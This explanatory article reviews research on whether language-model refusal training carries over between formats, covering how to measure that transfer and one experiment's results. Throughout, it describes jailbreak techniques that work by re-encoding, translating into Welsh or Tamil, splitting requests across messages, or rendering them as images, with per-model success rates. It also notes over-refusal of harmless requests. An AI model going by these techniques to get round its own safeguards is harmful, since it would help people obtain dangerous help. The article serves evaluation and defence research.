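# Does safety training carry over between formats? Jailbreaks that differ in structure but not in meaning

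## The question and the ideas behind it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take the same request in several formats. Someone who wants to bake bread without yeast can type the question in English ("How do I bake bread without yeast?") or in Welsh ("Sut mae pobi bara heb furum?"). They can split it over two messages, "I want to bake some bread" and then "How do I do it without yeast?" If the model can read images, they can upload a picture of the written words, which researchers call a typographic image. A model that understands all four versions should reply to each with much the same recipe.

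The model should also judge harm the same way in every format. If the question were one it should refuse, rather than one about baking, the danger would come from what a reader could do with the answer, and the answer would be the same whether the question came in English, in Welsh, in two pieces or as a picture. Yet a model may refuse such a request in plain English and answer it in another format. How far a model's refusals carry over between formats is a question about generalisation, meaning how it handles inputs unlike those it was trained on.

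### Safety training and two ways it fails

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection, and picks up languages, codes and facts in the process. Instruction training then teaches it to do what users ask, and safety training teaches it to refuse requests for harmful help, such as advice on committing a crime. Developers usually do safety training by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, with people or another AI system rating the model's answers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, point out that no such set can include every rewording of a harmful request. Safety training therefore has to generalise from a few examples of each kind of harm.

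A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, describe the attacker as someone who wants an answer to a prompt P, knows the model will refuse P, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. They sorted the results into refusals, answers on the topic of P, and unclear cases, including those where the model failed to understand P′.

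Wei and colleagues also proposed two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. A prompt can set style rules that look harmless but forbid the usual wording of a refusal, so the model must either break the rules or go against its safety training. When they reversed the rules in one such attack, neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 gave a harmful answer to any of their 32 test prompts.

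The other cause is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can understand formats that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training, so the model can follow some unusual harmful inputs without refusing them. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with a common computer encoding of text. GPT-4 answered one of 32 harmful prompts in plain English, but 11 when the prompts and the requested replies were encoded. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one of the encoded prompts, and 29 of its 32 outputs were unclear, because it could not read the encoding well enough. From this they argued that making models larger would not close the gap by itself and might widen it, since safety training would have to cover each new ability. They proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

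The evidence for the two causes was indirect because GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were closed models and outsiders could not inspect the data used to train them to refuse, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called these two causes a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

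Mismatched generalisation is the cause that concerns formats, but both causes can operate in the same prompt. Some researchers also take a broader view of what counts as surface. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaking in general as "a failure of invariance", in which the intent stays the same and the surface changes. On that view, the surface includes role play, hypothetical scenarios and instructions to ignore earlier rules. The narrower view, which treats these as part of what the user is asking, has the advantage that an experimenter can hold the content fixed and change only the format.

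### A definition built on linked pairs

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) turned the narrower view into a definition. They take two sets of potentially harmful inputs and a link M that pairs each input in one set with exactly one in the other. M might pair every English request with its Welsh translation, or every one-message request with the same text split across several messages. The link is "structural" if the two inputs in every pair have the same meaning and are equally harmful. An AI system is "M-link safe" if, whenever it responds safely to an input, it also responds safely to that input's partner.

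Let s(x) = 1 if the system's response to input x is safe and s(x) = 0 if it is harmful. M-link safety requires that s(M(x)) = 1 whenever s(x) = 1. If the condition applies in both directions, then s(x) = s(M(x)) for every pair. All translation links form one class of links, and all links between text and images form another. A safety mechanism solves a class if it makes the system M-link safe for every link in it, and the whole problem is solved once this holds for all reasonable classes.

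Broomfield and colleagues define a strong and a weak form of the goal. In strong structural safety generalisation, a safe response to one version of a request guarantees a safe response to every other version with the same meaning. The weak form requires this only for attacks that meet four criteria. Both versions of the input must mean the same thing. People must be able to explain the attack in simple terms, which includes translation but excludes the invisible pixel changes that fool image classifiers. The attack must work on more than one model, and it must work for many different harmful requests without being tailored to each.

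These limits make the problem easier to study. Linked pairs allow a direct comparison between formats, and they could also serve as training data, much as paired translations did for early language models. But the limits also exclude part of what Wei and colleagues described. Broomfield and colleagues leave out most competing-objectives attacks, because these can greatly change the meaning of the input. They also leave out some cases of mismatched generalisation, such as a request for an article in the style of a particular website, which has no plainer version with the same content. In their tests of turns, images and languages, models often treated linked inputs differently.

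Gibbs, Broomfield and colleagues presented an earlier version of *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* at the Safe Generative AI workshop in 2024. Its abstract groups multi-message and multi-image attacks with two older findings: safety training is weak in languages with little training data, and superhuman programs for the board game Go can be defeated. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced a "cyclic" attack, built around a ring-shaped group of stones, and one of its authors learned to play it by hand and beat a range of top programs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tried to remove this weakness through training in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one experiment they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program could usually beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power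 used for the defence, won 81% of games against it. The new attack was also cyclic. Human players found such variants subtly different and no harder to defend against, but the programs' defences did not carry over smoothly between them.

The comparison with Go supports the idea that training against one version of a weakness can leave similar versions unfixed, even in a narrow game with clear rules. It is looser than a comparison between two formats of one request, because two cyclic attacks are different board positions that share a pattern, whereas a translation restates the same content. Also, a Go program that loses its stones has made a mistake, while a jailbroken model is using an ability it has. Wei and colleagues drew this distinction between jailbreaks and most earlier work on adversarial inputs. According to the workshop abstract, solving the structural problem is necessary but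 not sufficient for defence against attacks in general.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists structural generalisation as one of three conditions for drawing conclusions from a safety test, alongside a large enough sample and inputs that resemble real use. If a kind of harm occurs in 1% of a model's answers, a test of 299 prompts has a less than 5% chance of missing it and wrongly certifying the model. Widely used test sets are larger than that. But if all the prompts are in plain English, a clean result extends to Welsh or to images only if safety generalises across formats, and adding more English prompts would not show that it does.

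### Consistency is not safety

M-link safety is a condition on pairs, and a model can meet it without being safe. The guarantee applies only when the model gives a safe response to a harmful request, so a model that complies with every harmful request satisfies the definition vacuously. A model that refuses everything also satisfies it, but is useless.

The same is true in less extreme cases. A model that responds harmfully to both members of 10 pairs out of 100, and safely to the rest, is M-link safe despite giving 20 harmful answers. A model that gives only one harmful answer across all 100 pairs is not M-link safe, because it responds safely to the other member of that pair. The definition is useful for finding a gap between formats, but judging safety also requires the number of harmful answers.

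A model can also appear safe in a format because it cannot read it. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost no harmful answers to encoded prompts, which would have looked consistent with its refusals in plain English. But this was because the model could not follow the prompts, not because its safety training had carried over to the encoding. The apparent consistency could disappear once a successor learned to read the code.

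The definition also doesn't penalise refusal of harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) presents about 10,000 prompts, grouped into clusters of close paraphrases, to catch models that accept one wording of a request and reject another. If a user asks about yeast-free bread in two ways and gets one recipe and one refusal, the inconsistency harms nobody but still shows that the model is reacting to words more than to meaning.

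*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that teaches a model to behave the same way when irrelevant material, such as a leading question or jailbreak text, is added to a prompt. The method made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to both. This kind of training improves safety only if the model already responds safely to the plain prompt. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, for example, the model learns to give a disguised request the same refusal it already gives the direct one. If it answered the direct request, the same training would teach it to answer the disguised one too.

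Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found a related limit outside jailbreak research. They trained two small models to ignore hints, such as a user's stated belief about which option in a multiple-choice question was right. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The models had learned to ignore hints without learning when they were useful. Similarly, a model trained only to treat two formats alike could still judge poorly which requests are harmful.

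### What counts as the same meaning

The definition depends on the claim that two inputs are equivalent. Broomfield and colleagues concede that no universal measure of distance in meaning exists. They accept either a clearly specified change that reasonable people would say preserves meaning, or a high similarity score from an embedding model. Such a model turns texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. Translation is the clearest case. A competent reader of both languages can check that the Welsh question about bread means the same as the English one, and the same recipe would answer both.

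Other papers use different working tests for whether two texts mean the same thing. *D-Judge* (2026), a study of rewritten model answers, kept a rewrite only if a language-inference model found that the original and the rewrite entailed each other. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives instructions for three levels of rewording, in which the new text keeps every entity, event and action, drops one of them, or drops as many as the writer likes. Only the strictest level would count as equivalence.

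*D-Judge* also exposes a weakness in requiring linked inputs to be equally harmful. Its dataset consists of pairs of answers that passed the test for equal meaning but received different harmfulness scores from Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier. If researchers use such a classifier to check that two texts are equally harmful, a difference in wording alone may change the result.

It is disputed whether changing a request's tense preserves its meaning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was often enough to get an answer, and Broomfield and colleagues cite this as another failure across equivalent inputs. But "How did people bake bread without yeast?" is not quite equivalent to "How do I bake bread without yeast?" A short history of flatbreads would fully answer the first question without providing the recipe that the second asks for.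 Andriushchenko and Flammarion scored each answer against the original request, so the answers they counted as successes did contain the harmful content it asked for. It remains unclear whether the model should have refused the historical question or answered it with less detail, and they suggest that models may perceive questions about the past as more benign.

Encoded text has one advantage over translation, since anyone who knows the code can recover the original words exactly. But the user usually has to add an instruction to decode the text, and often one about how to reply, and the plain request contains neither. These additions change the outcome. GPT-4 answered 3 of the 32 requests when Wei and colleagues encoded only the prompt, 2 when they asked only for an encoded reply, and 11 when they did both. Comparing a plain English request with an encoded one that includes instructions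 therefore mixes the effect of the code with that of the instructions. One remedy is to put the same instructions in both versions, as Broomfield and colleagues did when they compared the same encoded material in one message and in several.

Rewording can also weaken a request without anyone noticing. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) checked whether its reworded prompts kept the harmful intent of the originals, and criticises attack studies for leaving out this check. Indirect phrasing sometimes softened a request into an abstract question. The average effect of each kind of rewording on the frontier models tested was small, and where it was statistically significant it usually made the models safer. Individual responses still changed in both directions, with some harmful requests drawing unsafe answers only after rewording and a comparable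 share of harmless ones drawing refusals. A high success rate for a reworded attack is therefore weak evidence of failed generalisation until someone has confirmed that the reworded request kept its harmful intent.

People, too, sometimes respond differently to equivalent descriptions. Broomfield and colleagues mention the framing effect, in which people's choices change depending on whether the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss. They add that a person would be unlikely to react very differently to a request merely because it arrived in several messages, and that human inconsistency does not make robust AI systems any less important.

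### Three senses of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" and "generalisation" for several easily confused things. One is transfer across formats within a single finished model, which a tester checks by sending both members of a linked pair to the model and comparing the responses. The comparison can reveal a gap but cannot by itself explain it. With a commercial model, the tester rarely knows which formats appeared in safety training, so a refusal in Welsh may mean that English training carried over or that the developer also trained on Welsh.

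Researchers can answer that question more directly by leaving a format out of training and then testing the model on it. Such transfer sometimes succeeds. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model trained to respect limits on what it was authorised to do committed fewer profitable violations on 24 new tasks. The improvement held when the authorisation was reworded without changing its meaning, and when a limit that had applied overall in training applied to each account separately. The second change alters the rule as well as its wording, so the result covers more than format. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) examined the broader question of transfer between tasks, and found that safe behaviour was harder to extend to new tasks than unsafe behaviour.

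The third sense is the transfer of one attack between models, as when the Go player beat several programs with the same strategy. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, where they asked whether separately trained copies of a model fail on the same prompts. Broomfield and colleagues also use the word this way when they require attacks to transfer between models. Transfer of attacks harms a defender, whereas transfer of refusals between formats helps, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The question of whether safety training carries over between formats concerns what happens inside one model when a format is missing from its training. Attacks that transfer between models bear on that question only indirectly, by showing whether a gap is specific to one training run or common to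 many.

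## How transfer between formats is measured

The basic measure in jailbreak research is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. To find out whether safety training carries over between formats, a tester has to send the same model each request in both formats and sort these matched pairs by outcome. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Welsh. Equal success rates would not show that the model treats the languages alike, because the requests that succeed in English may not be the ones that succeed in Welsh.

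### Counting matched pairs

Suppose 20 of the 100 requests succeed in each language. The table gives two ways this could happen.

| Outcome of the pair | Same requests succeed | Mostly different requests succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both languages | 20 | 4 |
| Succeeds only in English | 0 | 16 |
| Succeeds only in Welsh | 0 | 16 |
| Fails in both | 80 | 64 |
| Success rate in each language | 20% | 20% |
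| Asymmetry | 0% | 89% |

Asymmetry is the share of successful attacks that work in only one of the two formats. If *a* requests succeed in both English and Welsh, *b* only in English and *c* only in Welsh, the asymmetry is (*b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*). It is zero if the same 20 requests succeed in both languages. If 20 requests succeed in each language but only four succeed in both, 32 of the 36 successful requests work in only one language, so the asymmetry is 89%. A developer who tested only in English would then miss 16 requests that the model answers in Welsh.

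*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an earlier account of Broomfield and colleagues' comparison of one-message and several-message attacks, uses the term "prompting structure asymmetry" for the share of successful attacks that work in only one format. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, this share was 50%, with 41.7% working only over several messages and 8.3% only as a single message. The two parts are worth reporting separately because the total doesn't show which format those attacks worked in. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several messages also worked as one, so all of the asymmetry came from attacks that worked only as a single message.

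### Subtracting chance

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. Suppose every request succeeds half the time, whatever the language. Of 100 pairs, about 25 will succeed in both languages, 25 only in English, 25 only in Welsh and 25 in neither. Of the 75 pairs with at least one success, 50 succeed in only one language, so the asymmetry is two thirds even though the language has no effect. Sending the English version twice would give the same asymmetry.

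More generally, if every request succeeds with probability *p* in either format, the expected asymmetry is about 2(1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*), which grows as successes get rarer. It is 67% at *p* = 0.5 and 89% at *p* = 0.2, which matches the figure in the right-hand column of the table. Those counts could therefore come either from a model that reliably answers 16 requests only in English and another 16 only in Welsh, or from one that answers any request one time in five, regardless of language.

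The success rate alone is not enough to predict how much asymmetry to expect from chance, because the asymmetry also depends on how the probability of success varies between requests. If a model always answers the same 20 requests and always refuses the other 80, repeating the test produces no asymmetry. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the spread of these probabilities can change while their average stays the same. They sampled repeated replies from Meta's Llama 2 chat models at different levels of randomness. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the chance of success fell for many prompts and rose slightly above zero for others.

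The tester therefore has to measure how often outcomes differ by chance, by sending each request twice in the same format and counting the differences. Suppose a request succeeds with probability *p* in English and *q* in Welsh, and that attempts are independent. An English attempt and a Welsh attempt then differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two English attempts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two Welsh attempts with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of these two same-language probabilities from the cross-language probability leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if the request is equally likely to succeed in both languages.

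This subtraction uses one-sided pairs as a share of all requests, not of successes. In the right-hand column of the table, 32 of the 100 pairs are one-sided. Language accounts for all 32 if repeats in the same language never differ, and for none of them if repeats also differ for 32 requests in 100. The 50% reported for Claude 3 Opus is a raw share, so some of it may be chance.

Results can vary between runs even when the tester switches off random sampling. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set models to always pick the most probable next word and then repeated the same tests. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, because small rounding differences in the computation sometimes changed a word and everything after it. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts on whether the model had refused also changed. A change of three verdicts in 100 matters much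 more when five attacks succeed than when 50 do.

### McNemar's test

Pairs with different outcomes in the two formats are called discordant. McNemar's test uses only these pairs to check whether the two success rates differ by more than chance would explain. If neither format is more successful overall, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one. The exact form of the test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

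The test also works for comparing two models, or two versions of one model, on the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared two models on 100 encoded harmful prompts and found seven discordant results, all in the same direction. The probability of a split this uneven by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016. In a comparison of two training stages of one model, five results were discordant, again all in the same direction. With so few discordant results, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even though all five agree.

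McNemar's test shows whether one format is more dangerous overall, but not whether the format changes the outcome for particular requests, which is what asymmetry is meant to reveal. If 16 requests succeed only in English and 16 only in Welsh, the test finds no difference, even if each of those 32 requests reliably succeeds in one language and fails in the other. Detecting these differences requires the repeat baseline.

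### The harm gap

A model may also refuse harmful requests in an unfamiliar format because it refuses everything in that format. Tests that use only harmful requests cannot detect this. The harm gap can, because it compares refusals of harmful and harmless requests:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests, both in the same format.

Two models might each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests written in some code. If one answers all 100 harmless requests in the same code, its harm gap is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. If the other also refuses 90 of the harmless requests, its gap is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Both models would score the same on a test with only harmful requests, although only the first is responding to the content of the requests.

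Zhang and colleagues took their harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that matches each harmful request with a harmless one on the same theme. Without this matching, a model could show a large gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests just by avoiding certain topics. They subtracted the gap in the encoded format from the gap in plain text to measure how much of its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart the model had lost. They also reviewed eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and found only one that reported how often models refused harmless requests in the transformed format. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had sent only a single harmless control prompt with each attack, to check whether the model could still answer correctly.

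The harm gap needs to be read alongside the two refusal rates behind it. A gap of 0.4 could come from an unsafe model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, or from a barely usable model that refuses all harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones. A gap of zero could come from a model that refuses nothing.

### Reading ability, templates and attempts

Before attributing a difference in refusals to safety training, a tester has to check that the model can read both formats. Zhang and colleagues asked their models to decode and restate both harmful and harmless requests. Testing both matters because a model that had more trouble reading the harmless requests might refuse them for that reason, which would shrink its harm gap. Success rates need the same check. In the scoring used by Broomfield and colleagues, a zero can mean either that the model refused or that it failed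 to decode the prompt, and their models understood very few of the Welsh and Tamil instructions shown as images.

The instructions that accompany an encoded request, called its template, can change the outcome by themselves. A template-only condition measures their effect by putting the same instructions around the unencoded request. Suppose the harm gap is 0.8 for the bare request, 0.5 with the template alone and 0.4 when the request is also encoded. The template then accounts for 0.3 of the drop and the encoding for 0.1. Zhang and colleagues tested four models this way and found that the template accounted for more of the drop in some, and the encoding for more in others.

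Each format also needs the same number of attempts. Many studies count a request as successful if any of several attempts gets a harmful answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed how much repeated attempts can raise the success rate without any change of format. They sent 50 harmful requests in plain English to a small Llama 2 model, and none succeeded on a single attempt. When they collected 100 replies to each unchanged request, their strictest judge found at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. If a comparison allowed 100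 attempts for an encoded version and only one for plain English, researchers could mistake the effect of repeated attempts for a failure of safety training to carry over.

Some published comparisons have allowed one attack far more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and the other scored 31% with a single attempt. They liken this to comparing two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack based on rewording led an attack based on layered fiction by 32 percentage points. When they gave the rewording attack fewer attempts and fewer separate searches, and allowed the fiction attack five replies instead of one, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points.

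Some formats give a tester more attempts than others, which is easy to miss. A tester who translates each request into four languages and keeps the worst answer has made four attempts, so a fair baseline would send the English request four times. Similarly, a conversation of five messages produces five replies. If any harmful reply counts as a success, the conversation gives the model more chances to fail than a single message does.

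### How far success rates depend on the judge

Most studies produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers use software to judge them. Nguyen and colleagues applied three automatic judges to answers from three small models. The first searched for common refusal phrases and counted the jailbreak as successful if it found none. The second was a classifier trained on human ratings of answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, given the scoring instructions from StrongREJECT, a widely used method for grading answers to harmful requests.

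The results differed most for requests translated into languages with little training data. Across 150 combinations of request and model, the attack success rate was 96.0% with the phrase search, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3-30B. Translation ranked first among eight attacks when scored with the phrase search or the classifier, and last when scored with Qwen3-30B. Much of the difference came from answers that neither refused nor helped. In a set of 50 answers from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English.

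No judge was always the strictest. The classifier found no successes for the layered-fiction attack, while Qwen3-30B found 56 in 150. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts in this study against independent human labels either, so 2.7% may not be the true rate. The three figures do show that a success rate for translated requests means little without a description of the judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors affect the measured success rate. If α is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate will on average be *t*α + *f*(1 − α). In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes in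 one system and counts more failures as successes in the other. The same could happen with two formats. If a judge recognises harmful answers more reliably in English than in Welsh, the model will look safer in Welsh than it is.

False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, then after 50 independent attempts per request it would count about 39.5% of requests as successful jailbreaks, even if every attempt had failed.

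Researchers can test a judge on answers whose correct label they already know. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on replies to harmless plain-text requests, where no jailbreak was possible, and it labeled 61% to 70% of them as jailbreaks. They stopped using it and measured refusals with a different judge. They compared that judge's labels on 200 answers with those of two AI models from other developers, which is a weaker check than comparing them with human labels.

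*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six published judges on two sets of English answers that people had already labelled. The first, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers from four models under five kinds of attack. Three people labelled each answer as a failure, a partial success or a success, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. The second, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight kinds of attack. It leaves out plain refusals, which makes the remaining answers harder to judge. Five of the six judges rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that only their methods would differ.

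JADES splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched human labels more often than the other judges' did on both sets. On JailbreakQR, they matched for 92.3% of answers, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench, which uses its own trained classifier. On JailMeter-Eva, the match was 95.2% for JADES, 93.0% for StrongREJECT and 85.5% for the JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict.

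Mu reports agreement with human labels rather than attack success rates, but the published figures for three judges are detailed enough to calculate the counts on JailMeter-Eva.

| Judge | Answers counted as successes, of 330 | False alarms | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 (22%) | – | – |
| JADES | 77 (23%) | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 80 (24%) | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85 (26%) | 30 | 18 |

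On this set, the choice among these three judges changes the count by at most eight answers in 330, or about 2.4 percentage points. The much wider range in the translation results came from cruder judges and from answers that strayed from the task. The JailbreakBench judge misjudged 48 answers, yet its overall rate was nearly correct because its false alarms and misses largely cancelled out.

Judging errors would not cancel out in a measure of asymmetry, because it depends on the verdict for each answer. Suppose the same 20 requests in 100 succeed in both formats, so the true asymmetry is zero. A judge with JailbreakBench's error rates on this set, making independent mistakes in each format, would mark about 12 requests as successful in both formats and 24 in only one. The measured asymmetry would be about two thirds (24 of 36). In most studies the effect would be smaller, since plain refusals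 are easier to judge. Repeating one format with the same judge would also capture random mistakes like these, but not a tendency to judge one format less accurately than the other.

Both of Mu's sets are in English, so the results give no direct evidence of how well these judges handle answers in Welsh or in code. Each set also comes from the same research as one of the judges, so the two may be based on the same assumptions about what counts as a success. JADES and JailbreakQR share an origin in this way, although JADES also did best on the other set.

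### Graded scores and cut-offs

Some judges give a score rather than a yes or no. In StrongREJECT, the judge decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

*z* = (1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. To calculate a success rate, researchers must choose a cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, while Broomfield and colleagues counted any score above zero, in any run, as a success. An answer rated 2 for both qualities scores 0.25, so it counts as a success only under the second rule.

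The cut-off can also reverse a comparison between formats. Suppose 20 of 100 English requests get answers that score 1, 80 of 100 Welsh requests get vague answers that score 0.25, and all the other requests are refused and score 0. The average score is 0.2 in both languages. If any score above zero counts as a success, the success rate is 20% in English and 80% in Welsh. If only scores above 0.5 count, it is 20% in English and zero in Welsh. The lower cut-off measures how often the model cooperates at all, and the higher one how often it gives substantial help. If a study publishes the individual scores, readers can calculate both rates.

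### A checklist for reading studies of transfer

- Did the researchers send the same requests to the same model in both formats, and report one-sided successes in each direction?
- Did they repeat at least one format to measure how often outcomes differ by chance?
- How many pairs were discordant, and could so uneven a split be chance?
- Did they report refusals of matching harmless requests in each format?
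- Could the model read the format, for harmless requests as well as harmful ones?
- Did the plain version of each request carry the same template and instructions?
- Did each format get the same number of attempts, and did the same rule turn those attempts into a success or failure?
- How often did the judge agree with people on answers in that format, and what score counted as a success?

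## An experiment that held meaning fixed across turns, languages and images

To test whether real models meet their definition of structural safety, Broomfield and colleagues wrote harmful requests in several linked formats and sent the different versions to the same models. The models all date from 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The comparisons between formats are still useful because the researchers designed the prompts to vary the format but not the request.

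### The two sets of prompts

The conversation tests used 4,136 disguised instructions based on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. A word-substitution code hid the harmful words, and the prompt explained how to recover them. In a harmless example from the study, "write an academic paper" becomes "build an interesting birdhouse". Each instruction appeared both as a single message and as the same text split across several, with versions of each asking for a reply in a simple letter code, in Welsh and in Tamil. These six variants gave 24,816 prompts in total.

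The researchers used a code because undisguised requests almost never succeeded in early tests, so a change of format could hardly have made them fail more often. The results therefore apply to splitting up coded requests, not plain English ones. Both versions of the prompt also included the same instructions about the form of the answer, so the experiment involved competing objectives as well as format.

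The image set has 500 harmful instructions, which language models wrote in five categories, including misinformation and privacy. The researchers machine-translated them into Welsh and Tamil, which make up only 0.012% and 0.047% of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages often used for pretraining, compared with 43% for English. In all three languages, each request appears as plain text, with its harmful phrase in one typographic image, and with that phrase split across several images. The English requests also have versions with coloured backgrounds instead of white ones and versions in a substitution code based on those colours, both in one image and in several. This gives 13 variants of each instruction, or 6,500 prompts in total.

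The conversation tests covered eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3, and two of Meta's Llama 3. The image tests covered six: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. The researchers switched off Google's adjustable safety filters to test the models alone.

The researchers sent each harmful prompt in the image set three times and graded the replies with StrongREJECT. They applied the lenient cut-off described earlier, which counts an attack as successful if any of the three replies scores above zero.

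### One message or several

On average, 21.0% of the coded requests succeeded as one message and 24.1% over several messages. These averages don't show the asymmetry already described for Claude 3 Opus, where 41.7% of the successes came only over several messages and 8.3% only as one. With GPT-3.5, a third of the successes came only as one message.

These figures first appeared in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* and rest on much less data than the 4,136 instructions suggest. The researchers ran 382 prompts once each and labelled the replies by hand, without StrongREJECT. They counted a reply as a success if the model appeared to attempt an answer, even one that was not necessarily harmful, and left out ambiguous cases. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MHJ (Multi-turn Human Jailbreaks)*, a catalogue entry for the labelled data, lists only 23 harmful goals, which means that many of the prompts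 asked for the same thing.

The percentages for Claude 3 Opus could come from as few as 12 successful prompts, with five working only over several messages, one only as a single message and six in both formats. If neither format were more effective, a split at least as uneven as five to one would have a 22% probability under McNemar's test. A larger count with the same proportions would be stronger evidence. The study did not repeat prompts in the same format, so it can't show how many of the prompts that worked in only one format did so by chance. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* acknowledges that random variation could affect the size of the asymmetry, but argues that it is unlikely to explain all of it, because several models lean clearly in one direction.

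Some of the asymmetry arose because models did not understand the request. GPT-3.5 understood 25% of the prompts as one message and 17% over several, while Claude 3 Opus understood 94% and 87%. When the researchers kept only the prompts that a model had understood, the average success rates rose to 28.7% for one message and 36.1% for several. Among requests that the model had understood in both formats, nearly all of those that succeeded in only one format did so over several messages. This suggests that many requests worked only as a single message because the model could not follow the longer version. The filter is imperfect because the researchers counted every refusal as understanding, including refusals that might have been a reaction to the odd-looking code.

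A similar filter, which counts only the prompts that models understood, makes the letter code look especially dangerous. Across all the prompts, asking for a coded reply made almost no difference. In a single message, 20.2% succeeded with that instruction and 21.7% without it, and over several messages, 23.7% and 24.5% did. Among the prompts that models understood, 38.6% succeeded with a coded reply and 22.9% without one in a single message, and 54.1% and 26.7% did over several. The researchers suggest that models had abilities that their safety training did not cover. But if a model had to understand a prompt for it to succeed, these rates imply that models understood only about half of the prompts that asked for a coded reply, and more than 90% of the others. The filtered comparison is therefore between quite different selections of requests.

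Broomfield and colleagues later tested five of the models with all three kinds of reply, using StrongREJECT and three runs. The table shows the success rate for one message, then for several.

| Model | Reply in letter code | Reply in Welsh | Reply in Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% → 27% | 61% → 30% | 32% → 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26% → 40% | 84% → 72% | 33% → 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% → 21% | 11% → 8% | 36% → 10% |
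| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% → 43% | 48% → 14% | 12% → 8% |
| GPT-4 | 42% → 48% | 58% → 4% | 19% → 3% |
| Average | 33% → 36% | 52% → 26% | 26% → 15% |

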